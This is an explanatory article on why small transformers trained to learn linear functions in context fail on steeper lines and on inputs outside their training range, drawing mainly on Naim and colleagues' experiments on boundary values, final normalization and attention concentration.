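# Why transformers trained to learn linear functions in context fail outside their training range

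## Learning a line from examples in the prompt, and the claim that transformers run regression

In in-context learning, a neural network learns a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Transformers, the networks behind current large language models, do this well, and one influential explanation is that they apply a textbook procedure such as linear regression to the examples. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) tested this explanation by training more than 30 small transformers on straight lines, f(x) = ax + b. The models were nearly exact on lines like those in training, but on steeper or higher lines their errors grew and their predictions stopped at fixed upper and lower limits. The researchers concluded that the models do not perform linear regression.

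### The task

The modern study of in-context learning starts with GPT-3, the language model that Brown and colleagues presented in 2020, as Atkinson and Harsha (2024) recount in their course notes *In-context Learning*. Give such a model a few French words with their English translations, then one more French word, and it supplies the translation. It is hard to say what is going on there, because the training text is vast and may already contain the answer. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, therefore swapped language for arithmetic. Their prompt is a sequence

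x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, x_k, f(x_k), x_query

and the model has to output one number, its estimate of f(x_query). The function f changes from prompt to prompt, so the examples are the only clue to it.

The prompt 1, 5, 2, 8, 10 contains the points (1, 5) and (2, 8), followed by the input 10, for which the model must predict f(x). Between the two points, x rises by 1 and f(x) by 3, so the slope a is 3 and the intercept b is 5 − 3 = 2. No other line passes through both points, so the answer must be 3 × 10 + 2 = 32. If the data contain no noise, further examples only confirm it.

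To train a model on this task, a program draws a new function and new inputs at every step, builds prompts from them, and adjusts the weights θ so as to minimise

E [ Σᵢ ( M_θ(x₁, f(x₁), …, xᵢ, f(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₊₁) )² ],

the expected squared error of the model M_θ summed over every position in the prompt. The expectation runs over two distributions that the experimenter chooses, one for functions and one for inputs. Nothing in the objective penalises errors on functions or inputs that those distributions never produce.

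Naim and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a model might have "learned" linear functions. In-distribution learning (their ICL₁) means accurate prediction when functions and inputs come from the same distributions as in training. Distribution-independent learning (ICL₂) means accurate prediction for every function in the class and every input, regardless of distribution. Garg and colleagues define learning in the first sense, since they require a small average error over stated distributions of functions and inputs.

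### Two ways to fit the line

Least squares picks the line ax + b that minimises the total squared error on the examples, Σ(axᵢ + b − yᵢ)², where yᵢ = f(xᵢ). For the two points above, the minimum is 0, at a = 3 and b = 2, and a closed formula gives these values directly. On noise-free data the method is exact for any line and any query, so it meets the distribution-independent standard.

Gradient descent reaches a fit by small corrections. Start with a = b = 0, so that the line predicts 0 everywhere and misses the two points by 5 and 8. The slope of the average error with respect to a and b tells which way to move each of them, and a number η, the learning rate, sets how far. With η = 0.1 the first step gives a = 1.05 and b = 0.65, and the prediction at 10 is 11.15. The second step brings it to 18.48, the tenth to 32.02. (By then b is still only 1.87. It takes hundreds more steps to creep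 up to 2.)

The learning rate has to suit the data. For these two points, any η above about 0.58 makes the corrections overshoot so far that the error grows. If the inputs are tripled to 3 and 6, the limit falls to about 0.085, so the error now grows even at η = 0.1, which worked for the original inputs.

Transformers are trained by gradient descent, which changes their weights. The disputed claim is that after training, with its weights frozen, a transformer carries out gradient descent or least squares on the examples in the prompt each time it makes a prediction.

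### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on vectors, so a learned linear map first turns each number in the prompt into a list of, say, 256 numbers, called its embedding. The prompt becomes a row of these vectors, called tokens, with one at each position. Each layer computes an update from the tokens and adds it to them. The running total at a position is its residual stream. Because layers add to this total rather than overwriting it, information from the embedding can reach the last layer.

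Attention moves information between positions. Learned matrices turn each token into a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To update the last position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every available position j, which gives a score z_j. The softmax function turns the scores into weights exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_r), all positive and summing to 1, and the layer adds the weighted average of the value vectors to the stream. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel with different matrices. Most transformers also have a small feed-forward network in each layer, which processes every position separately.

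Normalization limits the size of these vectors. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Multiplying a vector by a thousand before normalization therefore has almost no effect on the result. Standard models normalize once more at the end (the final normalization), and then a learned linear readout converts the last vector into the predicted number.

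### How well the trained models do

Garg and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch, without any text. It had 12 layers, 8 heads, vectors of 256 entries and 9.5 million weights. Each function had the form f(x) = w · x, with 20-dimensional inputs and no intercept, and the entries of both w and x came from a standard normal distribution. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, covering about 32 million different functions, and started with shorter prompts and fewer dimensions.

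On new functions from the same distribution, the transformer's squared error divided by the dimension was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Always answering 0 gives an error of about 1 on this scale. Least squares reaches exactly 0 at 20 examples, when there are as many equations as unknowns, so the transformer is nearly optimal. Simpler methods, such as averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples, do much worse.

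There is good evidence that the model does not store the functions from training and look up the nearest one. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among all 32 million training functions would leave an error of around 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct functions, where the best match would leave an error of about 0.5, and it did roughly as well as the original. They inferred, partly from tests with altered prompts, including rescaled ones, that the model encodes a somewhat general learning algorithm, but a low error does not show which algorithm it is.

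### One attention layer as one gradient step

Two papers from late 2022 proposed methods transformers might use to learn a line from examples in the prompt. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether transformers encode a small linear model in their internal vectors and fit it to the examples by a standard method. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) hypothesized that they learn from the examples by gradient descent. Naim and colleagues attribute to both papers the claim that transformers use such techniques and therefore achieve distribution-independent learning. The claim of distribution-independence is an inference, since both hypotheses are about the method and neither includes a claim of accuracy on every line and every input.

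The construction by von Oswald and colleagues is short enough to follow in full. It uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and takes the raw scores as weights. Each token holds a complete example, (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query token is (x_query, 0). Now consider what gradient descent would do, starting from zero weights. Its error on example i is the whole of yᵢ, so one step on n examples gives the weights (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction at the query is

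ŷ = (η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query).

That is already an attention sum, in which each example contributes a value (yᵢ) times its similarity to the query (xᵢ · x_query). A layer can compute it with query and key matrices that keep the x part of each token and set the y part to zero, so that the score of example i is xᵢ · x_query. The value matrix keeps only y, with the sign reversed, and the output matrix multiplies by η/n. The layer then adds −ŷ to the empty slot of the query token, and the readout reverses the sign.

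In the two-point example, we can allow for the intercept by attaching a constant 1 to every input, which gives (1, 1), (2, 1) and the query (10, 1). The dot products with the query are 11 and 21, and (0.1/2) × (5 × 11 + 8 × 21) = 11.15, which matches the prediction after the first step of gradient descent above.

The reversed sign is useful because the same layer also updates the example tokens, subtracting the current prediction from each yᵢ to leave the remaining error. A second layer can use that error to take the next step, so K layers can perform K steps.

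All this depends on conditions that practical transformers do not meet. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026) restate the one-step version and list its conditions: linear attention, input and output joined in one token, a starting weight of zero, a query token that attends to the examples but not to itself, and no normalization or other nonlinearity. They call the construction "highly idealized".

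One linear layer can do better than a plain gradient step if training adapts it to the inputs. Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, replaces the single number η in the layer's prediction with a learned matrix. If that matrix equals the inverse of the inputs' covariance (a table of how the inputs vary, separately and together), the sum reduces in one step to approximately w · x_query, the right answer. However, the matrix is fixed after training, so it suits inputs that vary as the training inputs did.

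### What the two papers proved and what they measured

Akyürek and colleagues proved by construction that a standard transformer decoder, with softmax attention, feed-forward networks and normalization, can carry out single steps of two regression algorithms. With a fixed number of layers and vectors whose size grows in proportion to the input dimension d, it can compute the prediction that follows from one gradient step on one example. With vectors that grow as d², it can perform one ridge regression update on one example. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights. More layers allow more steps. The theorems show what suffices to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm, in the paper's words.

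To test whether training finds anything similar, they trained transformers on noise-free regression in 8 dimensions. The main model had 16 layers, 4 heads and vectors of 512 entries. Its predictions differed from those of least squares by less than 0.01 in squared error for almost any number of examples, and were much further from those of nearest neighbours or one step of gradient descent. The match held even with fewer than 8 examples, where many weight vectors fit perfectly and least squares picks the smallest. This is stronger evidence that the model behaves like least squares than low error alone, because so few examples don't determine the correct answer and different methods give different predictions. Models with 8 or more layers matched least squares, those with 2 to 4 layers were closest to ridge regression, and a single-layer model was closest to one gradient step, though still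 not close.

These comparisons cover only the transformer's outputs on prompts from the training distribution. Akyürek and colleagues offered what they called preliminary evidence about its inner workings. In a 4-dimensional version of the task, they trained a small second network, called a probe, to read the least-squares weights from the transformer's internal vectors, and it succeeded at around layer 12. A linear probe did worse than a nonlinear one, so the model does not store the weights the way the constructions do.

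Von Oswald and colleagues examined both the weights and the predictions of a much simpler model, a single layer of linear attention trained on 10-dimensional noise-free regression with inputs between −1 and 1. Its predictions agreed almost perfectly with one step of gradient descent at the best learning rate, and its trained weights matched the construction after a correction for scale. The predictions still agreed when the researchers enlarged the inputs or the function's weights beyond the training range. Both methods got worse there, because a learning rate tuned to one range of inputs is wrong for another.

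Linear-attention models with several layers beat plain gradient descent run for the same number of steps. They matched a variant, GD++, that also transforms the inputs at every step, but for five layers the researchers had to tune two numbers per layer to get the match. For models deeper than two layers, they also clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 in both the transformer and gradient descent, so the errors of both level off far outside the training range.

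Adding standard transformer components made the fit to gradient descent worse. A single softmax head could not match a gradient step. Two heads came closer, since one can cancel most of the distortion that softmax introduces in the other. Adding normalization lowered both the accuracy and the agreement with gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues still thought their hypothesis could explain standard transformers, but noted that their findings covered only small models and simple regression. Inspecting weights has therefore provided little direct evidence that gradient descent explains the models Naim, Fouilhé and Asher later tested, which used softmax and had up to 18 layers.

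Others had noticed that training may not produce every algorithm a transformer can compute. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that an algorithm needs particular weights and that it is unclear whether training will find them, but takes the experiments to suggest that it does. Researchers also disagree about which algorithm transformers learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, rather than gradient descent.

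Matching the error of gradient descent is only weak evidence that a model runs gradient descent. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), a small linear-attention model fits lines with slope and intercept to an average squared error of 0.000058, about the same as four steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.5. Based on the known constructions for running gradient descent in a transformer, a model of that size seems too simple to carry out four steps.

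## What happens when functions and inputs leave the training range

Least squares and a much narrower method can give the same answers on data like those in training, but they give different answers on other data. There, in-distribution learning (ICL₁) is no longer enough, and a model needs the stricter distribution-independent learning (ICL₂). In 2026 Naim and colleagues defined ICL₂ exactly, requiring the prediction to lie within a fixed tolerance ε of f(x) for every line, every query and every set of examples that determines the line.

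A model fails the stricter test if it gives even one badly wrong answer on an extreme line. Even least squares fails it on a real computer once the numbers are so large that rounding errors exceed ε, so it matters how soon a model fails and in what way.

### How the 2024 tests worked

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher trained models with 1 to 18 layers. The smallest had one attention head and vectors of 64 entries, and the largest had 8 heads and vectors of 256 entries. Training took 500,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step. For the baseline models, slopes, intercepts and inputs came from the standard normal distribution, N(0, 1). Other models learned from uniform distributions such as U(−5, 5), in which all values between −5 and 5 are equally likely, or from a bimodal mixture of two normal distributions centred on −1 and 1.

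For each test, the researchers drew 100 new lines and averaged the squared error over all predictions except the first two in each prompt, since one point cannot determine a line. They tested every model on the same lines and inputs. σ is the width of the test distribution, measured as the standard deviation for a normal distribution and the half-width for a uniform one. At σ = 1, the test matches the baseline training. In a coefficient shift, a and b come from a wider distribution while the inputs stay as they were. In an input shift, the values of x leave the training range.

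Raw errors are hard to judge because the outputs grow with the coefficients. With inputs from N(0, 1), the average of f(x)² is 2σ², so a "zero predictor" that always outputs 0 has an error of about 2 at σ = 1 and about 200 at σ = 10.

### Steeper and higher lines

These are the squared errors under coefficient shift for models trained on N(0, 1):

| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 | σ = 10 |
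|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 26.9 | 53.0 | 153.2 |
| 6 layers, 4 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 16.8 | 87.9 |
| 12 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 11.9 | 73.5 |
| 18 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 10.3 | 64.6 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 1.75 | 4.01 |
| Zero predictor | 2.2 | 7.1 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 86.0 | 199.3 |

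Least squares would have zero error in every column. The 12-layer model's error is 0.0 at σ = 1 and 2, but rises to about 2% of the zero predictor's at σ = 3, 6% at σ = 5 and 37% at σ = 10.

That rising percentage is more informative than the rising error. If a method handled a line equally well at any scale, making the line ten times larger would multiply both its error and the zero predictor's by 100, leaving the percentage unchanged. The nearest-neighbour method behaves this way. It is crude on any line, but its error stays between 1.4% and 2.1% of the zero predictor's at every σ. By σ = 3 it is slightly more accurate than the 12-layer transformer, and at σ = 10 its error is 18 times smaller.

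Making the model larger does not reliably reduce the error. Larger models did better in this test, though going from 12 layers to 18 cut the error at σ = 10 by only 12%. In another of the 2024 tests, with models trained on N(0, 1) and test inputs from U(−1, 1), the largest model had the largest error. The errors at σ = 10 were 53.9 with 3 layers, 50.4 with 6 and 73.9 with 12, compared with 128.5 for the zero predictor.

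Removing the feed-forward (MLP) layers made little difference. In the test with U(−1, 1) inputs, a 12-layer model with attention alone had an error of 79.1 at σ = 10. A model without attention fails, as Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) found in *SSA*, because the examples cannot influence its answer.

The order of the examples also affects the transformer's error, whereas least squares gives the same line in any order. Sorting the examples lowered the 12-layer model's error from 73.9 to 58.6 at σ = 10 but raised it from 3.1 to 3.7 at σ = 5.

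### Boundary values

Much of the error arises because the model's predictions level off near the largest and smallest outputs that training could produce. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher tested a 12-layer model whose training slopes, intercepts and inputs all came from U(−5, 5), so its training outputs could range from −30 to 30 (5 × 5 + 5 = 30). They gave it examples of f(x) = 9x, a steeper line than any in training. The model followed the line fairly well while the outputs stayed within that range. Above x = 3.33, where the true line passes 30, the predictions stayed flat at about 30, and on the negative side they flattened near −30. The researchers call these limits boundary values and observed them in every transformer they tested, including those with attention alone.

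The predictions reportedly follow the function when its value lies between the two limits. When the value is just outside a limit, within a margin α that differs from model to model, the predictions stay close to that limit. Farther out, they become erratic and can land anywhere between the two limits.

The researchers also concluded that the largest and smallest values in training determine the limits. That fits the model trained on U(−5, 5), but other results fit less well. Two models trained on the same distribution, N(0, 1), gave predictions for f(x) = 10x that flattened at different heights, about ±13.7 with 12 layers and ±12 with 6, so the limits must also depend on the network. Both limits are also lower than the largest output in training probably was. A normal distribution has no maximum, but by a rough calculation, 32 million prompts of up to 40 points should include an output of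 around 20. In 2026 Naim and colleagues reported a model with a nonlinear encoder and decoder, trained on U(−1, 1), whose predictions settled at −0.39 for very large positive queries and 0.15 for very large negative ones, although outputs in its training could reach 2. Their later work attributes the existence of a limit to the final normalization instead.

Boundary values also don't account for all of the error under coefficient shift. A model that fit every line perfectly but cut off its answers at ±13.7 would have a squared error of about 0.1 at σ = 3, 2 at σ = 5 and 41 at σ = 10. The real 12-layer model had errors of 0.3, 2.9 and 73.5, so it also makes errors below those limits.

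### Does a wider training range help?

Training on larger numbers moves the limits outward. In the 2024 experiments, models trained on N(0, 10) did much better than the baseline models on steep lines but were less accurate on small values, and models trained on N(0, 100) did poorly in general. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher argued that a narrow training range is necessary for precision but inevitably limits generalization.

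Naim and colleagues tested this more systematically in 2026 with four models that differed only in their training range. During training, they drew slopes, intercepts and inputs from the range in the left column. For every test, they drew inputs from U(−1, 1) and coefficients from U(−σ, σ). The last row gives the expected squared error of always predicting zero, calculated as 4σ²/9.

| Training range | σ = 1 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
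|---|---|---|---|
| U(−1, 1) | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| U(−5, 5) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| U(−10, 10) | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| U(−100, 100) | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |
| Zero predictor | 0.44 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

Widening the training range from U(−1, 1) to U(−10, 10) cuts the error at σ = 10 by a factor of 55, but raises the error at σ = 1 from almost nothing to about 30% of the zero predictor's. The model trained on U(−100, 100) is useless at every σ in the table, even though all these lines lie inside its training range.

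Much of this may come from how training measures error. Training minimizes absolute squared error, so when a few outputs are huge, greater precision on small lines barely reduces the loss. The average squared output in training is 0.44 for U(−1, 1), about 78 for U(−5, 5), 1,140 for U(−10, 10) and 11 million for U(−100, 100). As a share of those averages, the errors at σ = 1 are, in the same order, 0.002%, 0.013%, 0.011% and 0.02%. The comparison is rough because the test inputs cover only a small part of the wider ranges, but the three wider models look about equally precise relative to the numbers they trained on. Naim and colleagues likewise don't treat the widest model's failure as a limit of the architecture, because the extreme range also greatly increases the size and variance of the targets. The figures support a trade-off for one architecture and one training procedure, but they don't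 show that it is inevitable.

The model trained on U(−5, 5) has an error of 0.03 at σ = 5, where its training coefficients end, and 1.61 at σ = 10. With inputs between −1 and 1, the outputs at σ = 10 cannot exceed 20, well below the limit of 30 seen with f(x) = 9x. Unfamiliar coefficients therefore cause some error even when the outputs are a familiar size.

### Inputs from an unseen interval

A model can fail outside its training range even when the new inputs are no larger in magnitude. In another 2026 experiment, Naim and colleagues trained a model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. It was accurate on the training interval, but its accuracy dropped sharply once the inputs fell below 0.

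In the paper's usual set-up, slopes a and −a are equally likely. If that holds here, reversing the sign of every input turns a test prompt into an ordinary training prompt for a line of slope −a. The test outputs would then have the same range as in training, so boundary values could not explain the failure. Least squares would handle both prompts equally well.

One unusual example in a prompt can also ruin the model's prediction. In their 2025 work on attention, Naim and colleagues drew the first input from N(0, σ) and everything else from N(0, 1). The error was 0.00006 at σ = 1, 0.05 at σ = 10 and 2.2 at σ = 100. At σ = 100, the model did no better than always predicting zero, which gives an error of about 2. A distant point that lies exactly on the line does not harm a least-squares fit.

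### The stored-projection hypothesis

If the models do not fit a line, something else must explain their in-distribution accuracy. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher ruled out averaging over nearby examples. They gave a model three points on f(x) = x, with inputs 0.0144, −0.4471 and −0.6244, and tested it at −0.5978. The model predicted −0.5951, whereas the average of the three example outputs is −0.3524. They also rejected plain memorization, because the training data are too extensive to store and the models can handle many lines that were not in those data.

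Their own hypothesis is that the model combines memory with interpolation. During training, the attention layers store many "projections", or mappings from inputs to outputs. For the first input of a new prompt, the model picks a similar stored input and returns roughly its output. This first prediction is usually wrong. Each further example rules out the mappings that don't fit, and the model interpolates between the rest. More layers and heads would help by providing more memory. Just beyond the training range, the closest stored value is at or near the boundary. Farther out, no stored value is close, and the model returns 0 or a number near it.

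The hypothesis fits the flat predictions and the failure on unseen intervals, but it explains the results for f(x) = 9x less well. At x = 3, no line from the U(−5, 5) training range exceeds 20, yet the model still follows 9x and predicts about 27. It must therefore be using quite different inputs or doing something more general than looking up neighbours. The hypothesis also does not specify what counts as close. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher acknowledge that they have "not fully shown" that transformers work this way, and they leave the probing of individual layers to future work.

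### Who has repeated the result

The paper first appeared in November 2024 and was last revised in August 2025, the year the German Conference on Artificial Intelligence published it. The same group did the direct replications. In 2025 Naim and colleagues again found near-zero error at σ = 1 and systematic errors above σ = 2. They also tested Llama 3.3 70B, a general language model from 2024, which had an error of 0.002 at σ = 1 and 48 at σ = 10. They told it to reply with a number and no explanation, so the test is weak evidence about models that can work through the arithmetic first.

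The 2026 repetition used U(−1, 1) for training and five sets of random lines for testing. At σ = 10, the error was 27.1 ± 2.3, or 65% of the zero predictor's error. Polynomials of degree 2 to 6 gave similar curves. Only the test lines varied across the five sets, so the results do not measure how much two training runs would differ.

Independent groups have found similar failures on related tasks. In the closest match, *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on linear functions of five variables with 20 examples per prompt. They then enlarged the functions' weights but kept the input distribution the same, which is a pure coefficient shift. Making the weights ten times larger multiplied the squared error by 10⁸. If the error had grown in proportion to the outputs, the squared error would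 have been multiplied by 100. The error of gradient descent with a fixed number of steps stayed at the same order of magnitude, because its safe learning rate depends on the inputs, which had not changed.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained transformers on 20-dimensional inputs confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace, then tested them on the directions left out of training and on the full space. Least squares can handle such inputs, but the transformers predicted well only on prompts like those in training. Confining the functions' weights instead of the inputs gave very similar results. Earlier, *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2023) had moved the mean of the inputs away from 0. Transformers lost accuracy gradually when the mean was 2 in every dimension and failed when it was 4. None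 of these studies repeats the one-variable experiments, but together they make it unlikely that the loss of accuracy is specific to one group's code.

Some earlier results look more favourable. Garg and colleagues reported that in-context learning survives shifts between training and test prompts, and between the examples and the query. Hill and colleagues think this success likely reflects a shift inside the prompt rather than a move away from the training data. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) shows mathematically that a trained transformer can tolerate a query from a new distribution but does worse when all the inputs in the prompt come from one. This fits the single linear-attention layer described earlier, whose prediction is proportional to the query but whose learned matrix is tuned to the training inputs.

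## Why predictions stop growing: normalization and attention

In 2024 Naim and colleagues conjectured that a model memorizes the largest and smallest outputs from training and then uses them as limits. They reasoned that only training could set the limits, because they had trained the models from scratch. In *Scaled Signed Averaging Improves In-Context and Early Learning Benchmark Performance* (2025), Naim, Bhar and colleagues inferred that attention produces the limits, because models without feed-forward layers also have them. But those models still have the final normalization, so the test doesn't show whether attention or normalization is responsible. In 2026 Naim, Bolte and Asher proved that the limits come from the final normalization.

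### Why the final normalization limits the output

Let z be the vector at the query position after the last layer, with d entries, mean μ and variance v. LayerNorm, the form of normalization described earlier, turns each entry zᵢ into (zᵢ − μ)/√(v + ε), where ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. The proof by Naim and colleagues then goes as follows:

1. The variance v is the average of the squares (zᵢ − μ)², so before the division these squares add up to d·v.
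2. After the division they add up to d·v/(v + ε), which is less than d. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the normalized vector is never longer than √d, however long z was.
3. A linear readout multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. The total cannot exceed the length of the vector times the length of the list of weights.

With a learned scale of 1 and no learned offset, normalization limits a vector of 256 entries to a length of √256 = 16. If the readout weights have length 2, every prediction lies between −32 and 32. The correct answer for the line 3x + 2 at x = 100 is 302, so the model is wrong by at least 270 no matter how many examples it gets.

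Other values of the learned scale and offset move the bound but do not remove it. The same argument applies to RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction of the mean, and to any continuous nonlinear readout. A transformer of this kind therefore cannot achieve distribution-independent learning over all x for any linear functions except flat lines.

Normalization inside the layers does not stop predictions from growing, because the embedded query, which grows with x, can still reach the end of the network through the residual stream.

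The theorem does not give the value of the limit, which depends on the weights learned in training. If the largest output in training is 30, the model needs weights that allow 30, but weights that allow 300 would not lower its training loss any further. This may be why the limits often fall near the largest and smallest training outputs, even if the model does not store those values.

### Limits for very large queries

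The 2026 paper defines boundary values slightly differently, as the values at which predictions settle when the query becomes very large. The values it reports make the memorization conjecture harder to defend. Predictions from the model with a nonlinear encoder and decoder settle at −0.389 and 0.146, far inside its training range of −2 to 2. Its average squared error on the training distribution was only 0.0000095, so it can produce numbers well beyond both limits. Predictions from a similar model for polynomials of degree 5 settle at −2.385 and 1.681, although its training outputs could reach 6 in either direction. If these models used memorized extremes as their limits, their predictions should settle near those extremes.

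Naim and colleagues offer a partial explanation, based on a single softmax attention layer with no normalization and no information about position. They prove that for a very large query x, the layer's output is approximately

x·a + b,

where the vector a depends only on the weights and the number of examples. The values in the examples affect only b.

This happens because the score between the query and a number t in the prompt is α·x·t, where the weights fix α for each head. The query's score with itself is α·x². If α is positive, that score outgrows all the others and the head ends up attending only to the query. If α is negative and x is large and positive, the head attends to the smallest number in the prompt, which adds a fixed amount to b. (If α is exactly 0, the head averages everything equally.)

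The final normalization divides the vector x·a + b by its size. If a and b are about equally long and x is 1,000, b makes up only about a thousandth of the total, so the division removes the factor x and leaves little except the direction of a. The prediction therefore approaches a constant that the examples hardly affect. The lemma doesn't strictly apply to the trained models, because they have 12 layers and normalize inside each of them, but it helps explain the observed behaviour.

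### Training without the final normalization

Naim and colleagues tested whether removing the bound is enough for a model to handle steep lines, using models trained with slopes, intercepts and inputs from U(−1, 1). The table gives the models' squared errors under coefficient shift. The last two rows are calculated for comparison.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
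| Standard model | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| Final normalization removed after training | 434 | 1,239 | 1,676 | 1,734 | 1,716 | 1,558 |
| Retrained without final normalization | 0.0000044 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 12.18 | 35.98 |
| Normalization scale doubled after training | 0.73 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 2.19 | 4.45 | 17.18 |
| Retrained with the scale fixed at 2 | 0.000009 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 5.76 | 13.22 | 38.68 |
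| Exact line, cut off at −2 and 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 26.0 |
| Zero predictor | 0.44 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 21.8 | 44.4 |

Final normalization limits the size of the model's output, which guarantees failure when the correct output is large enough, but removing that limit does not make the model fit steep lines. A model retrained without final normalization is excellent at σ = 1, yet its error at σ = 10 is 35.98, compared with 27.06 for the standard model.

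Removing the normalization after training is much less informative, because the readout learned to work with normalized vectors and so fails badly on raw ones even at σ = 1.

Doubling the scale after training cuts the error by about half at σ = 5 and by more than a third at σ = 10, which suggests that the standard model's predictions on steep lines are too small. However, it raises the error at σ = 1 to 0.73, which is worse than always answering 0. Retraining with the scale fixed at 2 loses the improvement, which is unsurprising because training can compensate for a larger scale by making the readout weights smaller.

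The calculated row for cut-off lines also supports this. A method that fitted every line perfectly but never answered beyond −2 or 2, the training extremes, would have errors close to the standard model's at every σ above 1. Similar averages do not prove that the model's predictions stop at ±2, but they suggest that much of the error comes from outputs that stay too close to the training range. The model retrained without final normalization has much the same errors up to σ = 3, and its predictions also grow too slowly when all the example outputs are scaled up. So the network seems to learn to keep its outputs small even without a bound. On steep lines with ordinary queries, the 2024 conjecture may have been right that the training range matters, though not about memorization.

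### Attention on too few examples

Naim, Bolte and Asher propose a second mechanism, in which attention concentrates on a small part of the prompt. Softmax weights grow exponentially with the scores, so a modest lead in score becomes a large lead in weight. Suppose one position's score is 4 higher than all the others, which are equal. With 5 positions, it gets 93% of the weight. With 80 positions, roughly the length of a prompt with 40 examples, it gets 41%, and reaching 97% takes a lead of 8. In the SSA paper, Naim and colleagues treat a lead of about 4 as enough for near-total concentration, which is true only of short prompts.

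They argue that unusually large inputs produce such leads. With a linear embedding, a number ten times larger becomes a vector ten times longer, and longer vectors can give more extreme scores. (The models in the 2026 paper normalize vectors before each attention step, which should weaken this effect.)

Their clearest example comes from a different task, judging whether every number in a sequence is positive. For the sequence 1, −2, 3, 70 the answer is no, but nearly all the attention goes to the 70 and the model answers yes. The model can still classify single numbers correctly, even when they come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 29, so it has the information it needs but does not combine it properly.

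Something similar happens with lines. Naim and colleagues gave a 12-layer model the function f(x) = x with the inputs 100, −1.09, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.42. The correct outputs are the same five numbers, but the model predicted −1.21, −0.28, 2.15, 0.96 and 0.65. The first two predictions come before the examples determine the line, but least squares would get the last three exactly right. The model missed them by 1.37, 0.70 and 0.23. These errors shrink as ordinary examples accumulate, so the 100 distorts the predictions, but the other examples still help.

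To measure the concentration, Naim and colleagues used the effective context size,

ECS = 1 / Σ aⱼ²,

where aⱼ is the attention weight on position j. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n positions, the ECS is n. If all the weight falls on one position, it is 1. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give about 1.85. In the first layer of the model for straight lines, the average ECS fell as the queries moved out of the training range, reaching about 1.8 at σ = 9.

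### Does the concentration cause the errors?

Naim and colleagues measured attention under an input shift, drawing the queries from U(−σ, σ) and leaving the examples as they were in training. But the errors in the table above come from a coefficient shift, where the queries stay in the training range. Attention may concentrate there too, but the published figures do not show whether it does.

A low ECS is also not necessarily harmful. It describes one head at a time. Eight heads that each attend to two positions could together cover several examples, and two examples are enough to determine a noise-free line.

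The better evidence comes from changing the attention and checking whether the errors go away. Naim and colleagues first flattened a trained model's attention by dividing all attention scores by a temperature T. This experiment did use a coefficient shift. The error at σ = 10 rose from 29.99 with T = 2 to 37.32 with T = 20, and to 40.75 with T = 1,000,000, where attention is practically uniform. At that highest temperature, the error at σ = 1 had also risen to 0.27.

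A trained model has no chance to adapt to such a change, so they also trained new models that used different attention rules from the start. Sparsemax and entmax can give some positions a weight of exactly zero. CosFormer replaces the exponential with a form of linear attention that includes a cosine term. The set regressor in the last row has no attention.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
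| Standard softmax | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27.06 |
| Softmax with a temperature | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 30.41 |
| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 29.71 |
| Sparsemax | 0.0001 | 0.68 | 32.93 |
| Entmax | 0.000004 | 0.76 | 28.06 |
| CosFormer | 0.000007 | 0.77 | 37.50 |
| Set regressor | 0.00007 | 2.27 | 41.92 |

None of the changes helps much at any σ, and at σ = 10 all of them do worse than standard softmax. Linear attention has no softmax to saturate, so its result is especially strong evidence against saturation as the cause.

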